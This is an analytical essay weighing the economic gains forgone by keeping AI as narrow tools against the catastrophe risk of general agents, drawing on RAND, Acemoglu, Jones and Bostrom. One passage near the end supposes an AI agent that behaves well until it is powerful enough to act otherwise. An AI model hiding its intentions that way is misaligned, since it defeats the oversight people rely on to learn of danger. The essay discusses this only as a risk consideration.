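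An agent that only improved AI algorithms would be as much of a problem for a narrow-only policy as one that only hacked, and its main product might be a more capable general model. A policy meant to prevent AGI would have to stop people from using the agent to build such models, and would give up any benefits of having AI improve general AI. Researchers could still use similar methods to improve a narrow system, such as one that designs proteins.

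### Ordinary work, one task at a time

Narrow tools can do some ordinary work, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that such work holds most of the value. Their own growth figures support this. Capital deepening accounted for about half of the rise in labour productivity, and much of that capital was specialised. A forklift lifts pallets and a payroll program calculates wages, while people do the rest of the job.

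Suppose narrow tools eventually did the tasks that take up half of the working time in every job, and people spent the saved hours on the remaining tasks. Output per hour would double, which would take about 37 years at the historical growth rate of 1.9% a year. That would be an enormous benefit by normal standards, but it could still be a small share of AI's potential if general agents could do whole jobs, because output would no longer depend on how many people were available to do the other half.

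Firms might not pay for all those tools. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examined tasks that computer vision could technically do, such as checking products for faults. If each firm had to build its own system, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay that goes to such tasks, and firms would mostly automate part of a task rather than all of it. The share rises when many firms use the same system, which gives general models an advantage over the ten thousand separate tools discussed earlier.

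General agents might also leave much ordinary work to people. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which computing power stays scarce even after AGI arrives. The computing power goes to work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, while people keep many jobs in hospitality and customer support because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. Customer support is an odd example, since firms already automate much of it cheaply. But if Restrepo is broadly right, a policy of allowing only narrow tools would give up less value from ordinary work than Erdil and Barnett's argument implies, because people would keep doing many of those jobs with or without general agents. More of the loss would then be in energy and science, where narrow tools have their best record but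 people still do much of the work.

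## What do growth models say is lost if AI remains a tool?

By the most direct estimate, nearly all of the economic gain would be lost if AI remained a tool. The results in Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) imply that by 2045, an economy that keeps AI as a tool would have only about 1% of the extra output that general agents would bring. But much of the difference comes from the model's assumptions that tools help only researchers, while agents can do anyone's job.

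The report, which RAND published in October 2025, compares two extremes without claiming to forecast either. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that help people. In Agent World, AI systems work on their own, do any job at least as well as a person, and can create more systems like themselves. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them smoothly, without a political backlash. There is little reason to suspect a bias towards agents, since the report's funders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. RAND also says donors don't influence its findings.

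### The equations

Both worlds use a standard formula in which output depends on equipment, labour and technology.

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Y | The economy's output | Calculated for each year |
| K | Equipment and buildings | Grows as people invest |
| A | Technology, or how productive each worker is with the same equipment | Grows by 0.9% in 2025 |
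| H | Human workers | Grows by 0.7% a year at first, slowing to 0.5% |
| N | AI agents | Grows with the stock of computing hardware |
| ω | The work one agent does, compared with one person | 1 to 10 |
| α | How strongly output responds to equipment | 0.35 |

With α at 0.35, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.65%. In Agent World, people and agents count as interchangeable labour. In Tool World, only people count as labour, so AI can raise output only by improving A.

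Research determines how fast A improves:

yearly increase in A = λ × R^β × A^φ

R is the effective number of researchers. The constant λ converts their effort into better technology, and Sytsma chose it to give the 0.9% growth in 2025. He sets β at 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the improvement. The last symbol, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects new research, and he sets it at about 0.45. Because that is less than 1, technology's percentage growth slows down unless research keeps expanding. If A doubled, it would take about 46% more researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. (Sytsma describes a higher φ as making ideas harder to find, but in his equation it makes technology grow faster.)

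The two worlds count researchers differently:

Tool World: R = human researchers × (1 + boost from tools)

Agent World: R = human researchers + AI researchers × productivity of each

In the model, the boost from tools ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so at best a researcher with AI does the work of 1.9 researchers without it. An AI agent doing research does the work of 1 to 20 people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware.

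### Three economies in 2045

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different combination of values from these ranges.

| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean output in 2045, where no AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Tools add 0.03 to output in 2045 and agents add 2.68, so tools deliver about 1% of the gain.

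A few extreme simulations pull up the average for agents. In some, Agent World ends up with hundreds or thousands of times the output of Tool World. The median is less sensitive to these cases. An economy that grows by 4.6% a year for 20 years ends up about 1.72 times as large as one that grows by 1.8%. Tools would then still deliver only about 4% of the gain, but the gain would be much smaller.

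The loss from stopping at tools would look much smaller in 2035, because in most simulations Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead. The figures above also leave out safety, though Sytsma does estimate how large a safety benefit would justify giving up the growth.

### How far the assumptions produce the result

If tools made researchers 50% more productive, the middle of Sytsma's range, technology would grow by 1.35% in the first year instead of 0.9%. Each percentage point of technology growth adds 0.65 points to output growth, so output growth would rise by 0.65 × 0.45, or about 0.29 percentage points. The reported average increase over 20 years is only 0.2 points.

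This gap is hard to explain, because the boost doesn't fade in the equations. Roughly extending the example to 2045 gives output about 7% higher than without AI, even if firms buy no extra equipment, compared with 3% in Sytsma's results. One possible reason is that he calibrated the 0.9% to include whatever help AI already gave researchers in 2025, which would leave less for tools to add. Even at 7%, tools would deliver under 3% of the mean gain from agents.

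The bigger limitation is that, in the model, only researchers get the tools. They make up about 0.5% of workers, and everyone else's work is affected only through researchers' discoveries. Yet Sytsma chose the range for the boost partly from studies that found AI tools raised productivity by 14% to 60% across various occupations. If tools made every worker 14% more productive, output would rise by about 9% under the same formula before any new investment, three times the whole effect of tools in his results. Tools in the model also can't prevent a flood or find a cancer earlier, though some of those benefits wouldn't show up in output anyway.

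Agents, by contrast, raise output as soon as they start working, even if they discover nothing. If the economy had as many agents as human workers, and each did the work of one person, output would rise by 57% with no new inventions or extra equipment. If each agent instead did the work of 5.5 people, the middle of the range for ω, output would be about 3.4 times its level without agents, which is close to the average result for Agent World.

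The most important number in the model turned out to be how much computing each agent needs, which mostly determines how many agents an economy can run. Sytsma measures it in petaFLOP-days, the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second completes in a day. At the favourable end of his range, an agent needs about 100 petaFLOP-days for a year of full-time work, which is roughly what one estimate of the human brain's computing power implies. At the other end, it needs 100,000. He calls this range "highly speculative", and says the same of the productivity of AI researchers, which also had a large effect. The share of output spent on computing hardware is also important, and ranges from 0.3%, close to recent spending, to 10%, which he compares to a wartime effort.

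Two further assumptions affect the comparison in opposite directions. The equation for Agent World leaves out the boost that tools give human researchers, although an economy with agents would surely keep its tools. This probably helps explain why Tool World comes out slightly ahead in about 2% of simulations, when agents are scarce and inefficient. The model also assumes that agents can replace people completely, which favours Agent World. If people had to keep doing a fifth of all work, and the rest were useless without it, effective labour could rise at most fivefold, however many agents there were. This limit would rule out the most extreme results, which greatly raise the average.

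Sytsma finds that simulated economies where agents do less than a quarter of the research gain little, while those where agents do at least 90% grow at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. He concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit. However, the simulations with the most AI researchers are also likely to be those where agents are cheap and plentiful in ordinary work, so the pattern doesn't show that replacing the last few human researchers causes the faster growth.

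### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, expects much less from AI as a whole. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, starts from a simple rule:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

He used the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI. From research on computer vision, he assumed that it would be worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade:

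4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

He then lowered the figure because the early studies of AI at work mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, puts Acemoglu's estimate at roughly 0.55% over the next decade, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind after two years of better models. Extra investment would make the effect on output somewhat larger, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts that effect at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

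The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the result depends heavily on its inputs. If automating all the exposed tasks were worthwhile, the same cost saving per task would raise productivity by 2.9%, more than four times as much. Agents that could do whole jobs would expose many more tasks to automation and might save much more on each.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises the estimate for counting only some of the ways Acemoglu thinks AI could affect productivity. His calculation includes the automation of more tasks and the help AI gives workers with their remaining ones. It leaves out better machines for tasks that firms have already automated and entirely new kinds of work. Both have mattered a great deal in the past. The tractor improved on earlier farm machinery, and hardly anyone had a job in software before computers. But new kinds of work take time to appear, so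 leaving them out is more reasonable for a ten-year forecast than for a longer one.

Sytsma notes that his estimate for Tool World, 0.2 points of extra growth a year, is close to Acemoglu's, which works out at 0.11 to 0.16 points. The similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the two models cover different gains. Sytsma's tools help only researchers, while Acemoglu counts savings on ordinary tasks and leaves out scientific breakthroughs, which he doesn't expect to matter much within a decade. Adding the two figures would make more sense, and gives a little over 0.3 points a year.

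Acemoglu also argues for domain-specific tools. He thinks generative AI could bring much larger gains if developers concentrated on giving reliable information to workers such as nurses, teachers and electricians. An electrician facing an unfamiliar fault needs an accurate diagnosis, and a model that can converse on any subject and write sonnets may be the wrong system to provide it. Acemoglu suspects that models are unreliable partly because developers have pursued general, humanlike conversation.

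This argument is about the direction of AI development, which Acemoglu's 0.66% doesn't measure. Many of the exposure ratings behind that figure assume a general language model with extra software, so the calculation can't separate the value of narrow tools from that of general assistants. An electrician's tool might also need a general model to understand a badly worded description of a fault. Still, if Acemoglu is right that specialised tools would be more reliable, a policy that pushed developers towards them could increase some of AI's benefits, which Sytsma's model doesn't allow for.

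### A model with no place for AlphaFold

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI development in more detail. Investment buys "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in hardware and software. Using more of it to train AI increases the range of tasks AI can do, and using more of it to run the trained systems increases the number of digital workers doing those tasks. These workers raise output, some of which pays for more computing.

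Users can change the model's assumptions. They can make people and AI harder to substitute for each other, raise the cost of expanding capital quickly, or add a resource that no investment can increase, such as land, which eventually holds growth back. In the model, workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. Reality would presumably fall between these two cases.

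GATE can't show how much narrow tools would deliver, because its only measure of AI capability is effective compute. AlphaFold took very little compute to train, so a model like GATE would give it almost no economic effect. GATE also leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI automation, so it can't represent a specialised tool that helps chemists discover a better battery without replacing any of them. Users could imitate a ban on general agents by assuming that full automation needs an unreachable amount of compute. This would stop AI from automating the last tasks, but it wouldn't add any benefits from tools.

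The essay *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* uses another automation model to study a middle case, in which people manage teams of agents. It predicts that AI will add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. In this case, people keep their jobs partly because somebody has to be legally responsible for the work and partly because many jobs have a physical or personal side. A doctor, for example, makes a diagnosis but also explains it to a worried patient.

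Three extra percentage points of growth a year for 20 years would make output about 80% higher, similar to the median result for Sytsma's fully autonomous agents. If that is right, agents under human management could capture much of the gain. A strict narrow-only policy would forbid these agents however closely people managed them, but Aguirre's Tool AI might permit some of them.

### Tools and judgement

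Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, because it lets people do more with the same mental effort. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, turned this idea into a model of someone who keeps improving a piece of work until they can't see anything else to improve:

value of the work = γ × M ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is the chance of spotting another worthwhile improvement each time, and M is the value of each improvement minus the cost of making it. Suppose a product designer spots another improvement 80% of the time and each is worth $100. On average she makes four improvements, worth $400 in total. Design software that raises the value of each to $150 adds $200. A colleague who spots another improvement 90% of the time makes nine on average, so the same software adds $450 to the value of his work.

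Tools are therefore worth more to people with better judgement. The model also shows why a system with judgement of its own could be worth even more. If an AI system helped the first designer spot improvements 90% of the time, her work would be worth $500 more without the design software. Narrow tools can spot some improvements, such as strengthening a part that would break under load, but noticing that customers don't want the product takes broader knowledge.

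A better AI tool can add little if the user doesn't know how to act on its output. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses AI to diagnose a disease. A more accurate diagnosis is valuable only if the doctor knows of a treatment.

Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that full automation may become less likely as tools improve. To automate a process fully, a firm has to specify in advance what the system should do in every situation. Better tools make human judgement more valuable, so the firm loses more by removing it. Sytsma's Agent World instead assumes that people become replaceable in every job. Which view is more accurate depends largely on whether agents acquire good judgement of their own, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI can already supply some. Their model explains how the gains arise but doesn't estimate their size across an economy, so it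 can't be used to correct Sytsma's 1% figure.

### Adding general assistants

A fairer comparison would separate narrow tools from general assistants. Sytsma defines Tool World as a collection of narrow systems, but the evidence he cites as consistent with it includes Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's customer support study, which examined a general assistant.

It would also let tools help ordinary workers directly, and let the economy with agents keep those tools. One formula could cover all three scenarios:

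Y = K^α × (A × ((1 + τ) × H + ωN))^(1 − α)

The new symbol, τ, is how much tools raise an ordinary worker's productivity. With narrow tools alone, τ might be fairly small, and N would be zero because there would be no agents. With general assistants, τ would be larger but N would still be zero. With general agents, N would be positive and people would keep the benefits of their tools.

The next table applies this formula to invented values to show how much of the output gain would remain without agents. It leaves out research and new investment.

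| How much tools raise each worker's productivity | Share of the gain if agents do as much work as all human workers | Share if agents do ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 37% | 8% |
| 100% | 55% | 14% |

Tools and assistants deliver more than half of the gain in one corner of the table and almost none in another. The loss from banning agents therefore depends on both how good the tools are and how many agents the economy could afford to run. Also banning general assistants would lower τ, perhaps from 50% to 15%, so the loss would be larger than the table shows for banning agents alone.

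Nobody has measured τ for a whole economy. The gain in the customer support study comes from a single job, and the research on programmers suggests that any wider study would have to measure finished work, not just activity.

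## How should the benefits forgone be weighed against the risk removed?

Most of the comparisons so far have assumed that general agents would work safely, which is what supporters of a narrow-only policy doubt. To include the danger, one can multiply the value of each path by its chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A narrow-only policy is then the better choice if:

(1 − *q*) × value with narrow tools > (1 − *p*) × value with agents

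Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if companies build general agents, and *q* is the chance that remains under a narrow-only policy. The formula gives a catastrophe a value of zero, as if it killed everyone. Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 with narrow tools and 150 with general agents, and *q* is 5%. The narrow-only policy is then worth 95. Building general agents is worth 120 if *p* is 20% but only 90 if *p* is 40%, and the two options are equal when *p* is about 37%.

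The hard part is valuing the two paths in terms that can be compared with everyone's death. Dollars of output are an obvious measure to start with, but not a very good one.

### RAND's price for safety

In his report for RAND, Sytsma puts no probability on catastrophe. He asks how large a benefit from outside his growth model, such as greater safety, Tool World would need in order to be as good as Agent World through 2045. He adds up each simulated economy's output over the 20 years and discounts it by 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents. He then converts output into welfare with a standard formula:

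welfare = *c*^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

In this formula, *c* is discounted output and γ is risk aversion, or how quickly extra output loses its value. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Extra benefit that tools need, in years of 2025 output | The same benefit as a boost to tools' total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 21% |
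| 2 | 2.2 years | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 years | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 10% |

These boosts are small, given that agents in the model end up with more than three times the output of tools. Most of that gap opens late, when discounting reduces its weight the most. More cautious planners ask for a smaller boost because the agents' results vary widely between simulations, and a more cautious planner gives less weight to the highest ones.

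The formula printed in the report for the boost appears to be upside down. It divides the tools' result by the agents' when it should do the reverse, so if agents were worth 1.23 times as much as tools, it would give a boost of −19% instead of 23%. The table seems unaffected, because 2.8 years of output is 23% of about 12 years, roughly the discounted value of 20 years of Tool World output.

The case with γ at 0.5 shows what such a boost means as a risk. Welfare is then proportional to the square root of output, so 23% more output gives √1.23, or about 1.11 times the welfare. A chance *p* of losing everything cancels the advantage if:

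(1 − *p*) × 1.11 = 1, so *p* ≈ 10%

If the narrow path carried a 5% risk of its own, the break-even point for agents would rise to about 14%.

In both figures, extinction counts as the loss of 20 years of output. Sytsma also considers a longer horizon, in which the gap in growth continues after 2045. The boost then has to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 years of output. But a catastrophe would destroy that longer future too, so a longer horizon doesn't simply favour agents.

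### Jones and the value of staying alive

The calculation breaks down once γ reaches 1. At γ = 2, for example, welfare is −1 ÷ *c*, which falls without limit as *c* approaches zero. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would then outweigh any gain, and a planner would have to reject every policy with some risk of extinction, including a narrow-only one. Giving extinction a welfare of zero doesn't help, because −1 ÷ *c* is always negative and the formula would then imply that people are better off dead however rich they are.

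Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, solves this by adding a constant that makes life worth living. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, bases the constant on how much Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. By his figures, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With γ at 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, welfare each year is:

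welfare = 7 − 1 ÷ *c*

That comes to 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth, which is a small gain to weigh against the risk of losing all 6.

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a fixed chance of extinction each year. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be one in three. With the same γ and a yearly risk of 2%, society should shut the AI down at once. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, it should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", but the model shows how much the best stopping time depends on them.

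In his second model, society takes a single risk of extinction, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half as many deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

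Longer lives change the answer far more than greater wealth does, except when γ is close to 1. An extra year of life keeps its value as people get richer, and years of life are also what extinction would take away.

The figures for γ = 2 come from this formula:

total welfare = 7 ÷ (1% + death rate) − 1 ÷ (1% + death rate + growth rate)

Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. Total welfare is then 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI and 10% growth. That is a gain of about 5%, which an extinction risk of about 5% would cancel. Using RAND's average growth rates, 2.0% for tools and 5.8% for agents, would lower that break-even risk to about 3.6%, even if the gap in growth lasted forever.

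Jones points out that his method treats a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also prevents everything that would have followed, so they would want lower limits on risk than his.

### What a delay costs

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that people can reverse a decision to wait, whereas a catastrophe caused by rushing would leave nobody to try again. If AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can build it later, once they can guarantee its safety, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

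The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He considers how many people could one day live happily across the reachable universe. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of those lives. But he concludes that a utilitarian, who counts all future lives equally, should care about making technology safe rather than fast. If the future lasted a billion equally good years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value, while one percentage point of extra safety would be worth ten million years of delay.

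That argument gives very little weight to people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only their interests, which strongly favors the opposite conclusion. About 62 million people die every year, so if the wait is long, "almost everyone" alive now will die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without surgery and might die during it.

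He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below:

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

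Bostrom's model supports much more caution once people can wait for safety to improve. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 20% and researchers cut it by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people die during that year, four-fifths of whom would have survived an immediate launch. That is a loss of about 2%, which nearly cancels out the gain, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, while little more than 1% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch. The best delay is then 9.4 years, when a launch would still have about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

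His practical advice is to move quickly until AGI is possible, then pause just before deploying it, when researchers could test the real system. A narrow-only policy would stop much earlier.

Bostrom accepts that narrow tools could weaken his case considerably. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now. He doubts this will happen soon, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials. But his model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, even though the treatments it develops would presumably need testing too. Allowing time for that testing would make launching early less attractive.

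Discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he doesn't claim that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objects, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for going faster "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and he sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65.

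RAND's report estimates only the economic output lost to delay. The table below shows how much output an economy would gain if agents became able to replicate on their own one year sooner.

| Discount rate | Median gain, in years of 2025 output | Range that covers 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 to 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.6 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.4 | 0.2 to 2.3 |

At the median rate, each month of delay means losing about 5% of a year's output. Sytsma therefore suggests that a very cautious planner would value tools and agents equally after a delay of about 24 months, when the lost output reaches 1.2 years' worth. This mixes two kinds of planner, since the 1.2 years comes from the highest risk aversion in his table and the monthly figure is a simple median. With the 2.8 years from the lowest risk aversion, the limit would be 56 months.

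The monthly figure is probably too high as well. Sytsma measures each year's gain as the difference between that year's output and the next year's, which includes growth that would have happened anyway. The same calculation for an economy that grew by 2% a year without agents would give about 0.2, so roughly a third of the median gain at the middle rate may not come from agents.

Going slowly is an option between rushing and stopping. Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman modelled a technology that offers large gains but might cause a disaster. According to Sytsma, they found that gradual adoption can be best because it gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is. Jones adds that their case for delay depends on the damage being hard to reverse. An AI catastrophe would meet that condition, but learning helps only if small accidents reveal the danger first. People would learn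 very little from an agent that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the other threats to civilisation that build up while people wait. As Bostrom describes the model, people should wait until the yearly percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from those other threats. If that risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile even when safety is improving quite slowly. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish actors would accept a higher risk.

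### Would a narrow-only policy remove the risk?

The policy can leave some risk in two ways, so *q* has two parts:

*q* ≈ risk from narrow tools + chance that the ban fails × risk if it fails

Narrow tools can be dangerous by themselves. Software that designs proteins for medicines might also help someone design a toxin. Bostrom worries that specialised AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, fly huge swarms of drones and disrupt politics, perhaps badly enough to start a major war. Aguirre shares some of these concerns. He expects tools to give malicious people expertise they once had to hire, and to make scams and manipulation much easier. He says tools aren't inherently safe, but they aren't inherently unsafe either, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He is unsure whether society can manage them.

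The ban would be hard to enforce, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret projects or to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security might give armed forces control of it. A government strong enough to prevent all this might become oppressive. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, which would make progress sudden and more dangerous once the pause ended.

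Better algorithms are a particular problem for Aguirre's proposal to cap the computation that goes into AI. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, developers could build the same system with half as much computation as the year before. A cap just low enough to prevent AGI today would be about 1,000 times too high after ten years, unless regulators kept lowering it.

Another reason to expect trouble comes from the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who argues, in Sytsma's summary, that agents inherently outperform tools at many tasks and are therefore more efficient economically. Suppose a purchasing tool takes ten seconds to suggest an order and a manager takes five minutes to approve it. The tool then spends 97% of its time waiting. A firm that lets the software place its own orders can place them about 30 times as fast, and its competitors will want to do the same. Firms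 can end up with agents this way without setting out to build them, simply by removing one approval after another.

Laws can counter this kind of pressure. Airlines still employ pilots, although autopilots do much of the flying and employing fewer pilots would presumably save money. But regulators can check whether a pilot is in the cockpit far more easily than whether a manager reads an order before clicking "approve".

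If Gwern is right, the better agents are than tools, the more a narrow-only policy gives up and the harder it is to enforce, because more people will break it. A country that feared a rival's agents would have a further reason to cheat.

As an invented example, suppose that agents built openly carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that narrow tools carry 1%, and that the ban has a 30% chance of failing:

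*q* ≈ 1% + 30% × 20% = 7%

The policy then removes 13 of the 20 percentage points. If secret projects were careless enough to double the risk to 40%, *q* would be 13% and the policy would remove only 7 points. If the ban failed and the agents turned out to be safe, they would still bring some of their benefits, so the loss would be smaller too.

### Which inputs decide the answer

Jones compares AI with no AI, but his formula can also compare agents with narrow tools. In the next table, agents bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, while narrow tools leave growth at 2% and achieve none, half or all of that reduction in mortality. Each entry is the largest extra risk of extinction worth taking to have agents instead of narrow tools.

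| Share of the fall in deaths that narrow tools deliver | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Half | 50% | 18% | 16% |
| All | 40% | 4% | 2% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, how far narrow tools can reduce deaths matters more than how far they can raise growth. If such a person puts the risk from agents at 20% and expects a narrow-only policy to remove all of it, they should choose agents if tools can't reduce deaths at all, but tools if they can deliver half the reduction that agents would. In Bostrom's model, better narrow medicine also reduces the harm from waiting, which further strengthens the case for the policy. With γ close to 1, wealth keeps so much of its value as people get richer that agents are worth a large risk whatever the tools achieve.

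Leftover risk raises all these limits. If *q* were 7%, the 18% in the middle of the table would become about 24%.

People who agree on every number could still disagree about whose lives to count. Future generations would inherit the benefits of AGI even if it arrived a century late, so counting them favours patience as long as waiting makes it safer. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The effect of discounting depends on whether AI reduces death rates. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them, because the model also counts the extra years that future people would live.

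All these limits also assume the choice is permanent. If the policy is only a pause, the value of the narrow path includes the chance to build agents later at lower risk, which could be worth more than anything the tools produce. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to Jones's model, and after a correction to the code in 2025, pausing was the best choice for some values of the inputs. But a pause has this extra value only if it makes agents safer and somebody eventually ends it. Bostrom fears that a temporary ban could become permanent because each generation of leaders finds a reason to wait a little longer. Aguirre's condition, a guarantee of safety, could have the same effect if nobody finds a way to meet it.
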